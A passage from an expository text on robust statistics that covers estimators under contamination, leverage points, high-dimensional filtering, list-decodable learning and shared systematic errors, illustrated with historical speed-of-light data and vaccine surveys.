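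They proved that the median and Huber's estimator are still inconsistent when the corruption is one-sided. Tukey's estimator is consistent if the good readings form a large enough majority and even the closest outlier moves away without limit as the sample grows. The second condition is plausible because the largest of n normal readings drifts slowly outwards as n increases, so outliers that always lie beyond it must drift outwards too.

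In the simulations, 20 percent of the readings were outliers, all placed the same fixed distance above the largest good reading. The table gives the average error, in standard deviations, over 100,000 simulated samples of each size.

| Estimator and position of the outliers | 25 readings | 100 readings | 400 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, outliers 3 beyond the largest good reading | 0.315 | 0.317 | 0.318 |
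| Huber, outliers 3 beyond, spread known | 0.412 | 0.414 | 0.415 |
| Tukey, outliers 3 beyond, spread known | 0.011 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Tukey, outliers 3 beyond, spread estimated by the MAD | 0.306 | 0.196 | 0.087 |
| Tukey, outliers 1 beyond, spread estimated by the MAD | 0.480 | 0.516 | 0.505 |

The last row gives little hope that the theorem helps in practice, since the error was still 0.386 with 6,400 readings. The cause is the MAD, which is itself inconsistent under contamination. With a fifth of the readings corrupted on one side, it overestimates the spread by 38 percent. This widens Tukey's cut-off from 4.7 to 6.5 standard deviations, and outliers inside the cut-off still influence the estimate. Underestimating the spread can be worse. In a run with 40 percent outliers and 1,000 readings, Tukey's estimator settled on the outliers when the assumed spread was less than about 0.55 of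 the true one.

Consistency also depends on the outliers being far away. An opponent who could place them anywhere would put them about two standard deviations from the centre, where Tukey's estimator is most sensitive. At 10 percent contamination, this would bias the estimate by nearly 0.2 standard deviations however large the sample, compared with at most 0.14 for the median. The median is therefore the better choice against a subtle opponent, although Tukey's estimator is preferable when the expected errors are lost decimal points.

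### Regression and corrupted inputs

In regression, each data point has an input x and an output y, and either can be wrong. Suppose a spring stretches 2 mm for every kilogram hung from it, and we measure extensions y of 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 mm for loads x of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 kg. The task is to find the slope θ in y = θx.

If the last extension is recorded without its decimal point, as 120 mm, least squares gives a slope of 9.12, while Huber's loss with a cut-off of 0.5 mm gives an acceptable 2.05. If the last load loses its decimal point instead, the point is recorded as 60 kg and 12 mm. Least squares then gives 0.227, and Huber's loss does slightly worse, at 0.202.

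The explanation lies in the equation that an M-estimator solves in regression:

Σ ψ(y_i − θx_i) x_i = 0

where ψ is the slope of the loss. Huber's loss keeps ψ within ±0.5, but the equation multiplies it by x. The five good points have loads that add up to 15, so together they can pull with a force of at most 7.5. The bad point alone can pull with a force of 30. It draws the line so close to itself that its own residual is only an eighth of a millimetre, and the good points are the ones that look like outliers. Statisticians call an input with this much power over the fit a *leverage point*. The influence function shows the same thing, since it is bounded in y but grows without limit in x, and a single corrupted input can break the estimator down.

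One remedy is to give distant inputs less weight. Using the median's constant pull, and dividing each point's pull by the size of its input, gives the median of the six ratios y/x, which is exactly 2 here. But large loads, when correctly recorded, carry the most information about the slope, and this method loses that advantage.

*Least trimmed squares*, which Peter Rousseeuw proposed in 1984, keeps the squared loss but applies it only to the points that fit best. The analyst chooses a number h between half of the points and all of them. The estimate is the line that minimizes the sum of the h smallest squared residuals. For the spring with h = 4, the slope of 2 fits five points perfectly, so its sum is zero and every other slope gives a larger one. For the ten readings of the crate with h = 8, the eight correct readings give the smallest sum, so the estimate is their mean, 69.95.

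Trying every subset of h points soon becomes impossible, so programs search in steps. They start from some line, keep the h points closest to it, fit a new line to those by least squares, and repeat. The sum of squares can't rise at any step, as *A generalized spatial sign covariance matrix* (2018) notes for the version that estimates a centre, but the search can stop before it finds the smallest sum. If it starts from the least squares slope of 0.227, the four closest points are the bad one and those for loads of 1, 2 and 3 kg. Refitting gives a slope of 0.207, the same four points remain the closest, and the search stops with a sum of about 45. To avoid this, programs usually start many times from very small random subsets and keep the best result. A single point determines a line through the origin, so there are six possible starts here, and five of them lead straight to a slope of 2.

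When least trimmed squares fits only about half the sample, its breakdown point is about 50 percent, but its efficiency on clean normal data is only about 7 percent. Analysts therefore often use it as the starting point for a redescending M-estimator. It appears to perform better when h, the number of points it fits, is close to the true number of good points. In simulations by Klooster and Nielsen, with h estimated from the data, its error was at most 0.002 standard deviations in samples of 100 or more normal readings with 20 percent outliers. This result also depends on the outliers lying beyond the good readings.

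### Many dimensions

Modern data sets often record hundreds or thousands of numbers about each item, and an analyst may want to estimate all their means at once. The simplest method takes the median of each coordinate separately. With 10 percent contamination, each median can be off by 0.14 standard deviations. An opponent can shift all the medians at once, so in d dimensions the estimate can be 0.14√d standard deviations from the true mean. That distance is 1.4 in 100 dimensions and 14 in 10,000.

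Deleting distant points doesn't solve the problem either. If the coordinates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, a good point in 10,000 dimensions lies about √10,000 = 100 from the centre, and very few good points lie closer than 97 or farther than 103. If the true mean is 0 and every corrupted point has the value 1 in each coordinate, the corrupted points lie exactly 100 from the centre and no single coordinate looks odd. If such points make up a tenth of the data, they move the mean by 0.1 in every coordinate, a total distance of 10. The coordinatewise median moves even farther, by 14. This is an extreme form of masking, in which outliers can move the mean a long way although nobody can recognise them one at a time. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe this as the central difficulty.

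Tukey proposed a better median in the 1970s. Every plane through a candidate centre splits the data in two, and the candidate's score is the smallest share of the data that any of these planes leaves on one side. The *Tukey median* is the candidate with the highest score. Its error is proportional to ε and doesn't grow with the dimension, but computing it is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time when there are many dimensions.

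Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found a way round this in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016). Their *spectral filter* uses the fact that a small group of points can move the mean far only by lying far out in some direction, which raises the variance in that direction. Suppose the good points have a variance of 1 in every direction and a tenth of the data is corrupted. To move the mean by 1, the bad points must lie on average 10 away from the good points' mean, which raises the variance in that direction to at least 9.9.

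The filter first removes points that are obviously too far away. It then computes the mean and covariance matrix of the remaining points and finds the direction of greatest variance, which is the matrix's leading eigenvector. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, the mean is a good estimate and the procedure stops. Otherwise, the filter removes points that lie far out along that direction, chosen so that most of them are corrupted, and repeats the process on the points that are left.

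In the 10,000-dimensional example, the variance is about 900 in the direction in which all coordinates increase equally. The good points lie within a few units of 0 in that direction and the bad points all lie at 100, so a single pass can remove the bad points.

The filter misses small shifts. Bad points that lie only 1 away on average can move the mean by 0.1 and leave the variance at 0.99. No method could catch every such shift, because an error of order ε is unavoidable even in one dimension. How close an estimator can come to that limit depends on what the analyst assumes about the clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane give the best possible orders of error. The last column evaluates them at ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, leaving out constant factors.

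| Assumption about the clean data | Best possible order of error | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, with variance 1 in every direction | ε | 0.01 |
| Tails no heavier than normal, variance 1 in every direction | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.02 |
| Variance at most σ² in every direction, nothing else | σ√ε | 0.1 |

The last error is much larger because genuine data with a bounded variance may contain a few extreme points. If 1 percent of a population lies 10 standard deviations out on one side, that group contributes 0.1 standard deviations to the mean. An analyst who sees such a group can't tell whether it is corruption or part of the population.

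For normal data with a known covariance, the filter has an error of order ε√log(1/ε), slightly worse than the best possible. If the covariance is unknown, the method of Diakonikolas and colleagues needs a number of samples that grows roughly as d²/ε². For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.1, that is about ten billion samples, ignoring constant factors.

These guarantees rely on a condition called *stability*, which *Streaming Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2022) also uses. It requires that deleting any small fraction of the clean points hardly changes their mean, or their variance in any direction. To use the filter, the analyst must therefore know roughly how much variance clean data should have. If the clean points vary more in one direction than the analyst assumed, the filter will delete some of them in that direction, which is another case of swamping. *Robust regression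 with covariate filtering* (2020) applies the same kind of filtering to the inputs of a regression, where it can remove leverage points before they distort the line.

### Distance from the bulk of the data

In each of these methods, a point's weight depends on how far it lies from a pattern that most of the data follow. Trimming uses a reading's rank, and M-estimators use its distance from the current estimate. Least trimmed squares uses the distance from the line that fits the closest h points, and the filter uses the distance from the centre along a suspicious direction. The methods differ in how quickly the weight falls with distance and in how they keep outliers from distorting the pattern. Because the pattern always comes from the data, a scale that adds 2 kg to every reading of the crate changes none of the distances, and so none of the points' weights.

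## Why can outlier rejection not detect an error that most of the data share?

Let T be an estimator that shifts along with the data, as the mean, the median and the usual M-estimators do. The residual of reading i is r_i = x_i − T. If a shared error adds b to every reading, the estimate becomes T + b and the new residual is

(x_i + b) − (T + b) = r_i

If a scale adds the same error b to every reading, the residuals and the MAD don't change. Every reading therefore keeps its weight, and the estimate moves by exactly b. In many dimensions the covariance matrix doesn't change either, so the spectral filter finds no suspicious direction. The usual checks fail for the same reason. The histogram keeps its shape, and the standard error and residual plot look just as they would with an accurate scale.

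Adding 2 kg to each of the ten weighings, including the two slips, moves Huber's estimate from 70.00 to 72.00 kg. The estimator still gives the two slips small weights, but it does not reduce the shared 2 kg error at all.

A constant error cancels when one measurement is subtracted from another. If a scale overstates the weight of two crates by the same amount, the difference between their weights is still correct. Hampel argued in 1997 that statistics fails for absolute constants, except in rather small samples, but works in a limited sense for comparisons within a well-mixed experiment, where slowly drifting errors largely cancel. Preference labels are also comparisons, so a rater who overvalues every response by 2 points does no harm. The bonus for a confident tone does harm because only one of the two responses gets it.

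### Two explanations for the same data

The shift argument covers only estimators that move with the data, but a second argument covers every method. Each reading is μ + b + e_i, so it depends on the true weight μ and the bias b only through their sum. A 70 kg crate on a scale that reads 2 kg heavy therefore produces readings with the same distribution as a 72 kg crate on an accurate scale, however many readings are taken. Any calculation on those readings has the same distribution of results in both cases. If it returns t, the error is |t − 70| in the first case and |t − 72| in the second. These add up to at least 2 kg, so the average error is at least 1 kg in at least one of the cases.

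Huber's proof about the median's maximum bias uses the same technique, but the two possible weights there were only 42 grams apart, while here they can be any distance apart.

Knowledge about the scale's bias helps, but any remaining uncertainty about the bias carries over to the weight. Suppose the maker states that the biases of such scales follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 1 kg. If the analyst knows nothing else about the crate and each reading has a random error of 150 grams, the uncertainty about the weight after n readings is √(1² + 0.15²/n) kg. This is 1.011 kg after one reading and 1.001 kg after ten, and it never falls below 1 kg.

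### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose 100 raters score an answer that deserves 5 points. Thirty give it 5, but the other seventy share a habit of adding 2 points, so they give it 7. The mean is 6.4 and the median is 7.

Now remove the 30 scores farthest from the median. These are the 30 correct ones, and the average of the rest is 7. Measuring the distances from the mean instead makes no difference, since the correct scores are 1.4 points away from it and the others only 0.6. Outlier rejection has increased the error from 1.4 points to 2. This is swamping on a large scale. (A corrupted share of 70 percent is past the breakdown point of any equivariant estimator. The error stops at 2 points only because the habit adds no more than that.)

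Real raters in the same group don't all give the same score. The errors in the table are calculated for very large samples in which each group's scores are normally distributed around its centre, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

| Share of raters who score 2 points too high | Error of the mean | Error of the median | Error of the mean after removing the 30% farthest from the median |
|---|---|---|---|
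| 10% | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 1.2 | 1.52 | 1.68 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.72 | 1.90 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 1.93 | 1.96 |

Robust methods do much better than the mean when a minority have the habit, and worse than the mean when a majority do. In every column, the errors at 30 and 70 percent add up to 2 because the two data sets are mirror images. In both, the robust estimates fall closer to the larger group.

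Hiring more raters doesn't help if each new one has a 70 percent chance of sharing the habit, because the estimate only becomes more precise around the wrong score. Going from 100 raters to 10,000 narrows the 95 percent confidence interval for the median from about 6.5 to 6.9 points down to 6.70 to 6.74. The correct score of 5 is then 163 standard errors from the estimate, up from 16.

This happened in two large surveys of Covid-19 vaccination in the United States in 2021. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared them and a smaller survey with the official count of adults who had received a first dose. One large survey recruited through Facebook and collected about 250,000 responses a week. By mid-May its estimate was 17 percentage points too high, with a margin of error too small to show on a chart. The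 other, run by the Census Bureau with about 75,000 responses a wave, was 14 points too high. An Axios-Ipsos panel of about 1,000 people was off by 4.2 points, and its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Such an error can arise even if every answer is true, because vaccinated people may be more likely to respond. An honest "yes" is not an outlier, so there is nothing to reject. Bradley and colleagues use an exact formula for the error of a survey average:

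error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here N is the size of the population, n the number of responses, σ the standard deviation of the answers in the population, and ρ the correlation between a person's answer and whether the survey records it. With roughly 250 million adults and 250,000 responses, the square root is about 32. For a yes-or-no question on which people split almost evenly, σ is about 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 then produces an error of 16 percentage points. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was less accurate than a simple random sample of 10 people would be.

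The same formula implies that if ρ and the sampled share of the population stay fixed, the number of standard errors between the estimate and the truth grows in proportion to √n. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies this to a poll taken before the 2024 presidential election. In that poll, states with larger samples had larger errors in the predicted vote for Donald Trump.

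### What a short list of answers can offer

An analyst who suspects that most of the data are bad can use *list-decodable learning*, a framework that Balcan and others introduced in 2008. The algorithm returns a short list of candidate answers, with a guarantee that at least one is close to the truth. In *Learning from Untrusted Data*, Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) studied data in which only a fraction α comes from the distribution of interest and the rest can be anything. At α = 1/2, for example, the bad half may be a shifted copy of the good half, so any single answer could be wrong, but an algorithm can return one answer for each half.

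For estimating a mean, Charikar and colleagues proved that the list needs at most

1 / ((1 − δ)α)

candidates, rounded down, where the analyst chooses δ between 0 and 1/2. A smaller δ can shorten the list but loosens the guarantee on the error, which is proportional to 1/√δ. With δ = 0.1, the limit is 2 candidates if half of the data are good, 3 if 30 percent are, and 11 if 10 percent are.

The list can be this short because every candidate needs support from a fraction α of the data, and candidates that are far apart can't have much of their support in common. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) sketches a proof for normal data. Suppose there were 4/α candidates, so far apart that at least half of the good distribution around each one lies closer to that candidate than to any other. The points closest to each candidate would then make up at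 least α/2 of all the data. Together, these groups would hold at least 4/α × α/2 = 2 times the whole data set, which is impossible because they don't overlap.

The list can't be much shorter either. *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2017) gives the example of data made up of 1/α equally large, normally distributed groups, all far apart. Any group could be the real one, so the list must contain an approximation to each group's centre.

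For the hundred raters, an analyst who trusts only that at least 30 of them are right would put 5 and 7 on the list. That is a real gain over the median, which offers 6.7 or 7 and gives no hint of any alternative. But the candidates are rough. For all the analyst knows, the 30 good raters could be the most generous or the strictest of the seventy, so the right score could also be somewhat above or below 7. Diakonikolas and Kane point out that the error often has to grow without limit as the good fraction shrinks to zero. For normal data with a variance of 1 in every direction and a list whose length is at most a fixed power of 1/α, the smallest achievable error is of order √log(1/α). Chen and colleagues showed that a longer list can do better. To guarantee an error of η, it needs a length of about

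exp(C × log²(1/α) / η²)

for some constant C, whatever the number of dimensions. Halving the permitted error multiplies the exponent by four, so the price of accuracy rises steeply.

All these guarantees require some good data. If all 100 raters have the habit, their scores cluster around 7 and the list contains nothing near 5. The same problem occurs with ten weighings on the same scale if it reads too high.

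The data also cannot show which answer on the list is correct. The scores would look the same if the seventy were right and the other thirty consistently scored 2 points too low. Taking the larger group gives 7 here, but the analyst has to supply that rule. In *List-Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly-PCA Time* (2020), the mean of each cluster is likewise an equally valid solution, so asking for a single one is ill-posed. Choosing one requires outside information, such as a few verified labels. Charikar and colleagues expect the number of labels needed to grow only with the logarithm of the length of the list.

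### Traces of a shared error

The two steps at the start of the argument assume the same b for every observation. In many real cases, though, a shared error affects some raters, laboratories or kinds of answer and not others. An error that varies in this way changes the residuals, so it may be detectable.

A shared error is easier to see when it is large relative to the scatter. If 70 percent of scores come from one normal group and 30 percent from another with the same standard deviation, the histogram has two peaks only when the centres are more than about 2.7 standard deviations apart. A habit that shifts scores by 2 points therefore produces two peaks only if the standard deviation within each group is below about 0.74 points. If it is 1 point, the scores form a single, slightly lopsided hump with a skewness, a standard measure of lopsidedness, of −0.27. Chance alone often produces that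 much skewness in a sample of 100, but hardly ever in a sample of 2,000. Even in the larger sample, the analyst can conclude that there are two groups only by assuming that each group's scores are symmetric, and real scores may simply be skewed.

For a shared error to leave a trace, the data must also include observations with different amounts of it. According to *Analytical Bias*, results from different laboratories or methods often disagree by far more than the uncertainty each laboratory reports. Repeated measurements under unchanged conditions show little of this disagreement, so a chemist with a single instrument sees only good agreement. Even several observers may not be enough, because their errors may be correlated. Karl Pearson found surprising correlations of this kind in 1902, according to Hampel, who knows of no study of them since.

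The two large vaccine surveys asked Americans nearly identical questions, yet at the end of March 2021 their state-level estimates of willingness to get vaccinated differed by 8.5 points on average. Comparing them showed that at least one was wrong. But both overestimated vaccine uptake, and the small survey that disagreed with them was much closer to the truth. In mid-May, the median of the three surveys would have been 14 points too high, and an average weighted by the number of responses would have been about 16 points too high.

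Weighting the data by recorded features could correct only part of the error. The share of people without a college degree was nearly 20 points lower in the Facebook sample than in the population, and these people were less likely to have had the vaccine. Giving them more weight would have lowered the estimate, bringing it closer to the truth. But the Census Bureau already adjusted its survey for education and race, and its estimate was still off by 14 points. Comparisons over time didn't cancel the error either, because it grew between January, when it was only a few points, and May. Bradley and colleagues could measure these errors only because they had an official count to compare the estimates with.

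Suppose an analyst of preference scores records how confident each response sounds and finds that confident responses score one point higher. This difference has two possible sources. Raters may add β points for the tone itself, and confident responses may really be better by γ points, for instance because a writer who knows the answer hedges less. The analyst can learn only the sum β + γ = 1 from the scores. Subtracting the point is correct if it is all bias, but introduces an error if it is all quality. This is the same problem as the crate and the scale, except that the possible bias depends on a feature of the response instead of being constant.

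When most people are wrong, the few who are right may not be any more confident. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, tested this with questions about American state capitals. Most of their respondents wrongly thought that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who knew better were about as confident as the rest.

They also proved that no method based on votes and confidence alone can always succeed, even if everyone reasons perfectly. Their counterexample has two questions with opposite correct answers. On both, two-thirds of the people answer "yes" and are 67 percent sure, while one-third answer "no" and are 83 percent sure. On the first question, the correct answer is "no", but the evidence that everybody shares beforehand favours "yes" by 7 to 5. A "yes" vote is weak evidence here, because 95 percent of people would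 vote "yes" if it were correct and 67 percent would even if it were wrong. On the second question, the correct answer is "yes", but the shared evidence favours "no" by 2 to 1. A "yes" vote is strong evidence here, because 67 percent would vote "yes" if it were correct and only 17 percent if it were wrong. Bayes' rule gives "yes" voters the same confidence on both questions, and likewise "no" voters, so votes and confidence cannot distinguish the two questions.

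Prelec and colleagues avoid the problem by also asking each person to predict how the others will vote. Their method chooses the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. On the Philadelphia question, those who said "yes" expected nearly everyone to agree with them, and those who said "no" expected to be outvoted. The share of "yes" votes was lower than the average prediction, so the method chose "no". Over 490 questions, it made 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote.

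## What happened when robust estimators were tested on measurements with known answers?

Nobody can measure a shared error from the affected data alone. But for some old measurements of physical constants, the original readings survive and physicists have since found the right answer. Stigler (1977), in *Do Robust Estimators Work with Real Data?*, used such measurements to test estimators at a time when most studies relied on theory or simulated data. He applied eleven estimators to twenty data sets: observations of the Sun's parallax from 1761, measurements of the Earth's density from 1798, and measurements of the speed of light from around 1880. The Sun's parallax is the angle that the Earth's radius would span if seen from the Sun, and it gives the distance between them. He scored the estimators by comparing their results with the modern values.

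Lightly trimmed means did somewhat better than the plain mean, but the plain mean did well against many of the newer estimators. According to *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (2025), a mean that drops a tenth of the readings at each end was often among the very best, although a 1982 study by Rocke and colleagues did not quite confirm this. Statisticians have disagreed about how much to trim. Some, including Stigler and Huber, favour 5 or 10 percent at each end, and others favour 20 or 25 percent.

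These results were awkward for a field that had spent more than a decade developing replacements for the mean. How much they count against robust estimators depends on the kind of errors in the data.

### Michelson's hundred readings

Michelson made 100 determinations of the speed of light in air at Annapolis in June and July 1879. Statisticians usually quote them in km/s above 299,000, so 850 means 299,850. On this scale they range from 620 to 1,070. Stigler considered 734.5 the correct value for this experiment, according to *Michelson*, a page in DASL, an online library of teaching data.

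| Estimator | Estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 852.4 | 117.9 |
| Mean without the 10 lowest and 10 highest | 852.25 | 117.75 |
| Mean without the 25 lowest and 25 highest | 849.0 | 114.5 |
| Median | 850.0 | 115.5 |

The four estimates lie within 3.4 km/s of one another, and the best of them is 114.5 km/s above Stigler's reference value for the true speed. That reference value is also uncertain. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* reverses Michelson's correction for the air and gets a true value of about 299,700 km/s, some 34 km/s below Stigler's. The choice of reference value therefore changes the errors about ten times as much as the choice of estimator.

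A robust estimator can correct little in Michelson's data, because 95 of the 100 readings are above the true value of 734.5. Trimming ten readings from each end removes all seven that are within 20 km/s of the true value, since they are among the ten lowest.

For convenience, Stigler split the readings into five consecutive sets of 20. The next table gives three estimates for each set.

| Set, in order of time | Mean | Mean without the 2 lowest and 2 highest | Median |
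|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 909.0 | 920.0 | 940.0 |
| 2 | 856.0 | 853.1 | 845.0 |
| 3 | 845.0 | 852.5 | 855.0 |
| 4 | 820.5 | 820.0 | 815.0 |
| 5 | 831.5 | 827.5 | 810.0 |
| Average error | 117.9 | 120.1 | 118.5 |

The mean was the least accurate of the three estimators on all 100 readings together, but the most accurate overall when the same readings were divided into five sets. This was mostly because of the first set, where a few low readings pulled the mean down towards the true value but had little effect on the median.

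The average error reveals little about an estimator's precision here because the shared error is so large. Suppose the estimates from many such sets are centred 116 km/s above the truth and vary around that centre by about 20 km/s. Their average distance from the truth will be 116 km/s, because the closer estimates balance the farther ones. An estimator that varied only half as much would have the same average distance. On clean normal data the median's random error is 25 percent larger than the mean's, but that disadvantage would not show up in this kind of score.

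### Two wild readings in Newcomb's data

Simon Newcomb timed light over a fixed path in the summer of 1882. *Historical Data Sets*, an appendix to a statistics textbook, lists his 66 readings as nanoseconds above 24,800. Most lie between 16 and 40, but there are two outliers, −2 and −44. The modern value on this scale is 33.02.

Robust estimators reduce the error in this case. The mean of the 66 readings is 26.2, which is 6.8 nanoseconds below the true value. The median is 27, and deleting the two wild readings by hand gives 27.75. Two newer robust methods in *Density Power Downweighting and Robust Inference* (2019) give 27.62 and 27.57. Protection against the outliers therefore removes at most 1.5 nanoseconds of the error. At least 5.3 nanoseconds remain because most of the readings are too low, with only 8 of the 66 above the true value.

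Even this improvement was partly luck. The two outliers were low, like the shared error, so limiting their influence moved the estimate towards the truth. If they had been equally far above the other readings, the mean would have been the best estimator.

| Estimator | Actual readings | Error | Outliers moved to the high side | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.2 | 6.8 | 29.3 | 3.7 |
| Mean without the 6 lowest and 6 highest | 27.4 | 5.6 | 28.0 | 5.0 |
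| Median | 27.0 | 6.0 | 28.0 | 5.0 |

In the altered data, two blunders partly cancel the error that the measurements share. If estimators were scored by their distance from the truth, the mean would score better because it does not resist the blunders.

Removing the two outliers from the 66 readings also makes the mean look more precise. Its standard error falls from 1.3 to 0.64, so the true value goes from about 5 standard errors away to more than 8, even though the mean is now closer to it.

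Henry Cavendish's 29 measurements of the Earth's density are a fairer test, because any shared error in them is small compared with the scatter. Their mean is 5.448 grams per cubic centimetre, the median is 5.46, and the mean without the two lowest and two highest values is 5.456. The modern value is about 5.51, only 1.5 standard errors above the mean. The two robust estimates are about 0.01 closer to it than the mean is.

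Knowing something about the apparatus would have helped more. Cavendish replaced a suspension wire with a stiffer one after the sixth measurement. The first six measurements average 5.31 and the other 23 average 5.48, so leaving out the first six cuts the error in half. This may also be partly luck, since the two averages differ by only about 1.7 standard errors.

### The dispute over Stigler's test

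Twenty years later, Hampel called the study misleading and said that ignoring systematic and "semisystematic" errors and their consequences was a basic conceptual flaw. He added that when this came up in the discussion of the paper, Stigler ended the discussion with a mathematical error. This is an opponent's account, and "ignoring" seems too strong, at least for the constant part of the error, because Stigler did consider the bias of his data sets.

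Hampel's objection to the ranking looks right. A fair test of robust estimators needs data in which a minority of bad readings cause much of the error, but in Michelson's data such readings cause almost none of it. One could instead score an estimator on how well its estimate from 20 readings predicts the centre of a much longer series from the same instrument. A constant bias would then not affect the comparison.

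But there is also a good argument for Stigler's choice of target. Michelson wanted to know the speed of light, and cared about the centre of his readings only as a guide to it. The study showed that, for this purpose, replacing the mean with a more sophisticated estimator gained little on measurements like these. It is therefore good evidence about how much robust estimation can improve the accuracy of a physical constant, though it doesn't help much in deciding which robust estimator is best.

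### Semisystematic errors

The term that Hampel used comes from Newcomb, who analysed such errors in astronomical measurements in 1895. A *semisystematic error* stays roughly the same for a while and then changes, for instance because the background conditions drift. It is therefore neither independent from one reading to the next, like a random error, nor constant throughout, like the 2 kg on the heavy scale. In symbols, reading i in period j is

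x_ij = μ + b + s_j + e_ij

where s_j is the error that all readings in period j share, and the other terms are as before. With J periods of m readings each, the variance of the overall mean is

σ_s²/J + σ_e²/(Jm)

where σ_s and σ_e are the standard deviations of the two kinds of error. More readings within the same periods reduce only the second term. The constant b doesn't appear in the variance at all.

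Michelson's readings seem to contain semisystematic errors. Single readings within the five sets have a standard deviation of 74 km/s, so if all the readings were independent, the means of sets of 20 would have a standard deviation of about 17 km/s. The means actually have a standard deviation of 34 km/s, and a discrepancy that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 1,000. It implies a σ_s of about 30 km/s and raises the standard error of the overall mean from 8 to about 15 km/s. Stigler's reference value is still nearly 8 of these larger standard errors from the mean, so semisystematic errors can't account for most of the gap.

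Rejecting outliers does not help here, because a shift of 30 km/s is less than half the scatter of single readings and no reading stands out. The cause of the shift is also hard to find. Michelson worked on 18 days, at temperatures from just under 60 to 90 degrees Fahrenheit. *Michelson, the Master of Light, and his data* finds little sign that his results varied with temperature, but Eisenhart reported that they did, even after Michelson's correction.

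Real errors don't change at regular intervals of twenty readings. Hampel uses the term *long-range dependence* for correlations that fade so slowly that even distant readings remain linked. His group found it in about 3,000 measurements of the speed of light published in 1935, and in hundreds of weighings of a 1 kg standard at the US National Bureau of Standards. It was present even in stretches that looked stable.

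The 135 chemical measurements with a variance of the mean 20 times too large, mentioned earlier, come from a paper of 1927 by William Gosset, who published as "Student". A correct confidence interval for their mean would be √20, or about 4.5, times as wide as the usual one. In the simplest model of long-range dependence, the variance of the mean is

σ²/n^α

with α between 0 and 1. Independent readings would have α = 1. Gosset's series fits α = 0.39, which makes extra data much less valuable. Halving the standard error takes four times as many readings if they are independent, but about 35 times as many at α = 0.39.

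The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys reanalysed several series of measurements in 1939 and found that those with fewer extreme readings tended to have stronger correlations. Hampel knew of no one who had followed this up. If the pattern is general, standard errors are least trustworthy for the series with the fewest extreme readings, where a robust estimator makes the least difference.

*Comparing the data of Michelson and Newcomb* cites a 1972 paper in which the statistician William Youden pointed out that reported intervals for physical constants covered random error but not systematic error, which was typically larger. The usual 95 percent interval for Michelson's 1879 readings runs from 837 to 868, more than 100 km/s above the reference value. After he added 92 km/s for the effect of the air, his figure for the speed in a vacuum was about 152 km/s too high. In 1924, using improved versions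 of similar techniques, he obtained 299,796 km/s, within 4 km/s of today's value.

### Why differences fare better

Hampel's claim that statistics works for comparisons but not for absolute constants follows from the formula for x_ij. If the experimenter measures two things, A and B, in the same period, both sets of readings contain the same b and the same s_j, so both errors cancel in the difference but not in the average of A alone. (In small samples the slower errors matter less, because the random error is still large.)

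This works only if the conditions being compared are well mixed over time. Suppose Michelson had sent light through one tube during his first 20 readings and through another during readings 61 to 80, and the tubes made no difference. The two averages would have been 909 and 820.5. By the usual formula, the standard error of this 88.5 km/s gap is about 23, so he would have reported a clear effect that didn't exist. Alternating between the tubes within each period would have prevented this. With 50 readings for each tube, the standard error of the difference would have been about 15 km/s, and the resulting interval would have been roughly right as long as the shared error stayed constant within each period.

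Regression slopes are also comparisons, because they depend on how the output changes between one input and another. A constant error in the output moves the line up or down without changing its slope. Hampel counts regression among the main successes of applied statistics and thinks this partly explains its success. Long-range dependence can still make such comparisons much less precise, and he recommends small blocks of experimental units to limit the loss of precision.

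*Historical Data Sets* includes an experiment in which Charles Darwin used such blocks to test whether cross-fertilised maize grows taller than self-fertilised maize. For each pair, he took one seed of each kind that had germinated at the same time and planted them on opposite sides of the same pot, so that poor soil or a dry pot would affect both plants. In 13 of the 15 pairs the crossed plant was taller, but in the other two it was shorter by 8.4 and 6 inches. The mean difference is 2.6 inches in favour of the crossed plants, and the median difference is 3 inches. Nobody can now tell whether those two pairs were blunders or just unlucky plants. A robust estimator is useful in either case because it limits their influence. The pairing has already removed the errors that both plants in a pot share.

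## Do robust methods help at all when the form of the model is wrong?

A scale that reads too high shifts the centre of the model but doesn't change its form. The form is wrong when, for example, a student fits a straight line to the distance a stone has fallen over time. No slope is correct, so it isn't obvious what the estimate should approach as the sample grows.

Huber studied this question for maximum likelihood in 1967, and the econometrician Halbert White extended his work in 1982. White showed that the estimate still converges to a definite limit, called the *pseudo-true parameter*, which may not be the quantity the analyst wanted.

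Suppose the data come from a density g, and the model offers a family of densities f_θ. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average of log f_θ(x_i). In a large sample that average approaches its expected value, which splits into two parts:

E[log f_θ(X)] = E[log g(X)] − D(g‖f_θ), with D(g‖f_θ) = E[log(g(X)/f_θ(X))]

The first part doesn't depend on θ. The second, D, is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which is zero when the two densities agree and positive otherwise. So, in the limit, the θ that maximises the likelihood also minimises the divergence. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, reviewing White's later book on the subject, describes this as convergence to the best approximation to the truth rather than to the truth itself.

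If lost decimal points contaminate the weighings of the crate and the analyst assumes a normal distribution, the pseudo-true weight is the mean of all the readings, including the bad ones. The median and Huber's estimator have different limits because they use different loss functions. Here those limits are closer to the crate's true weight, since most of the readings follow the model.

### A line fitted to a curve

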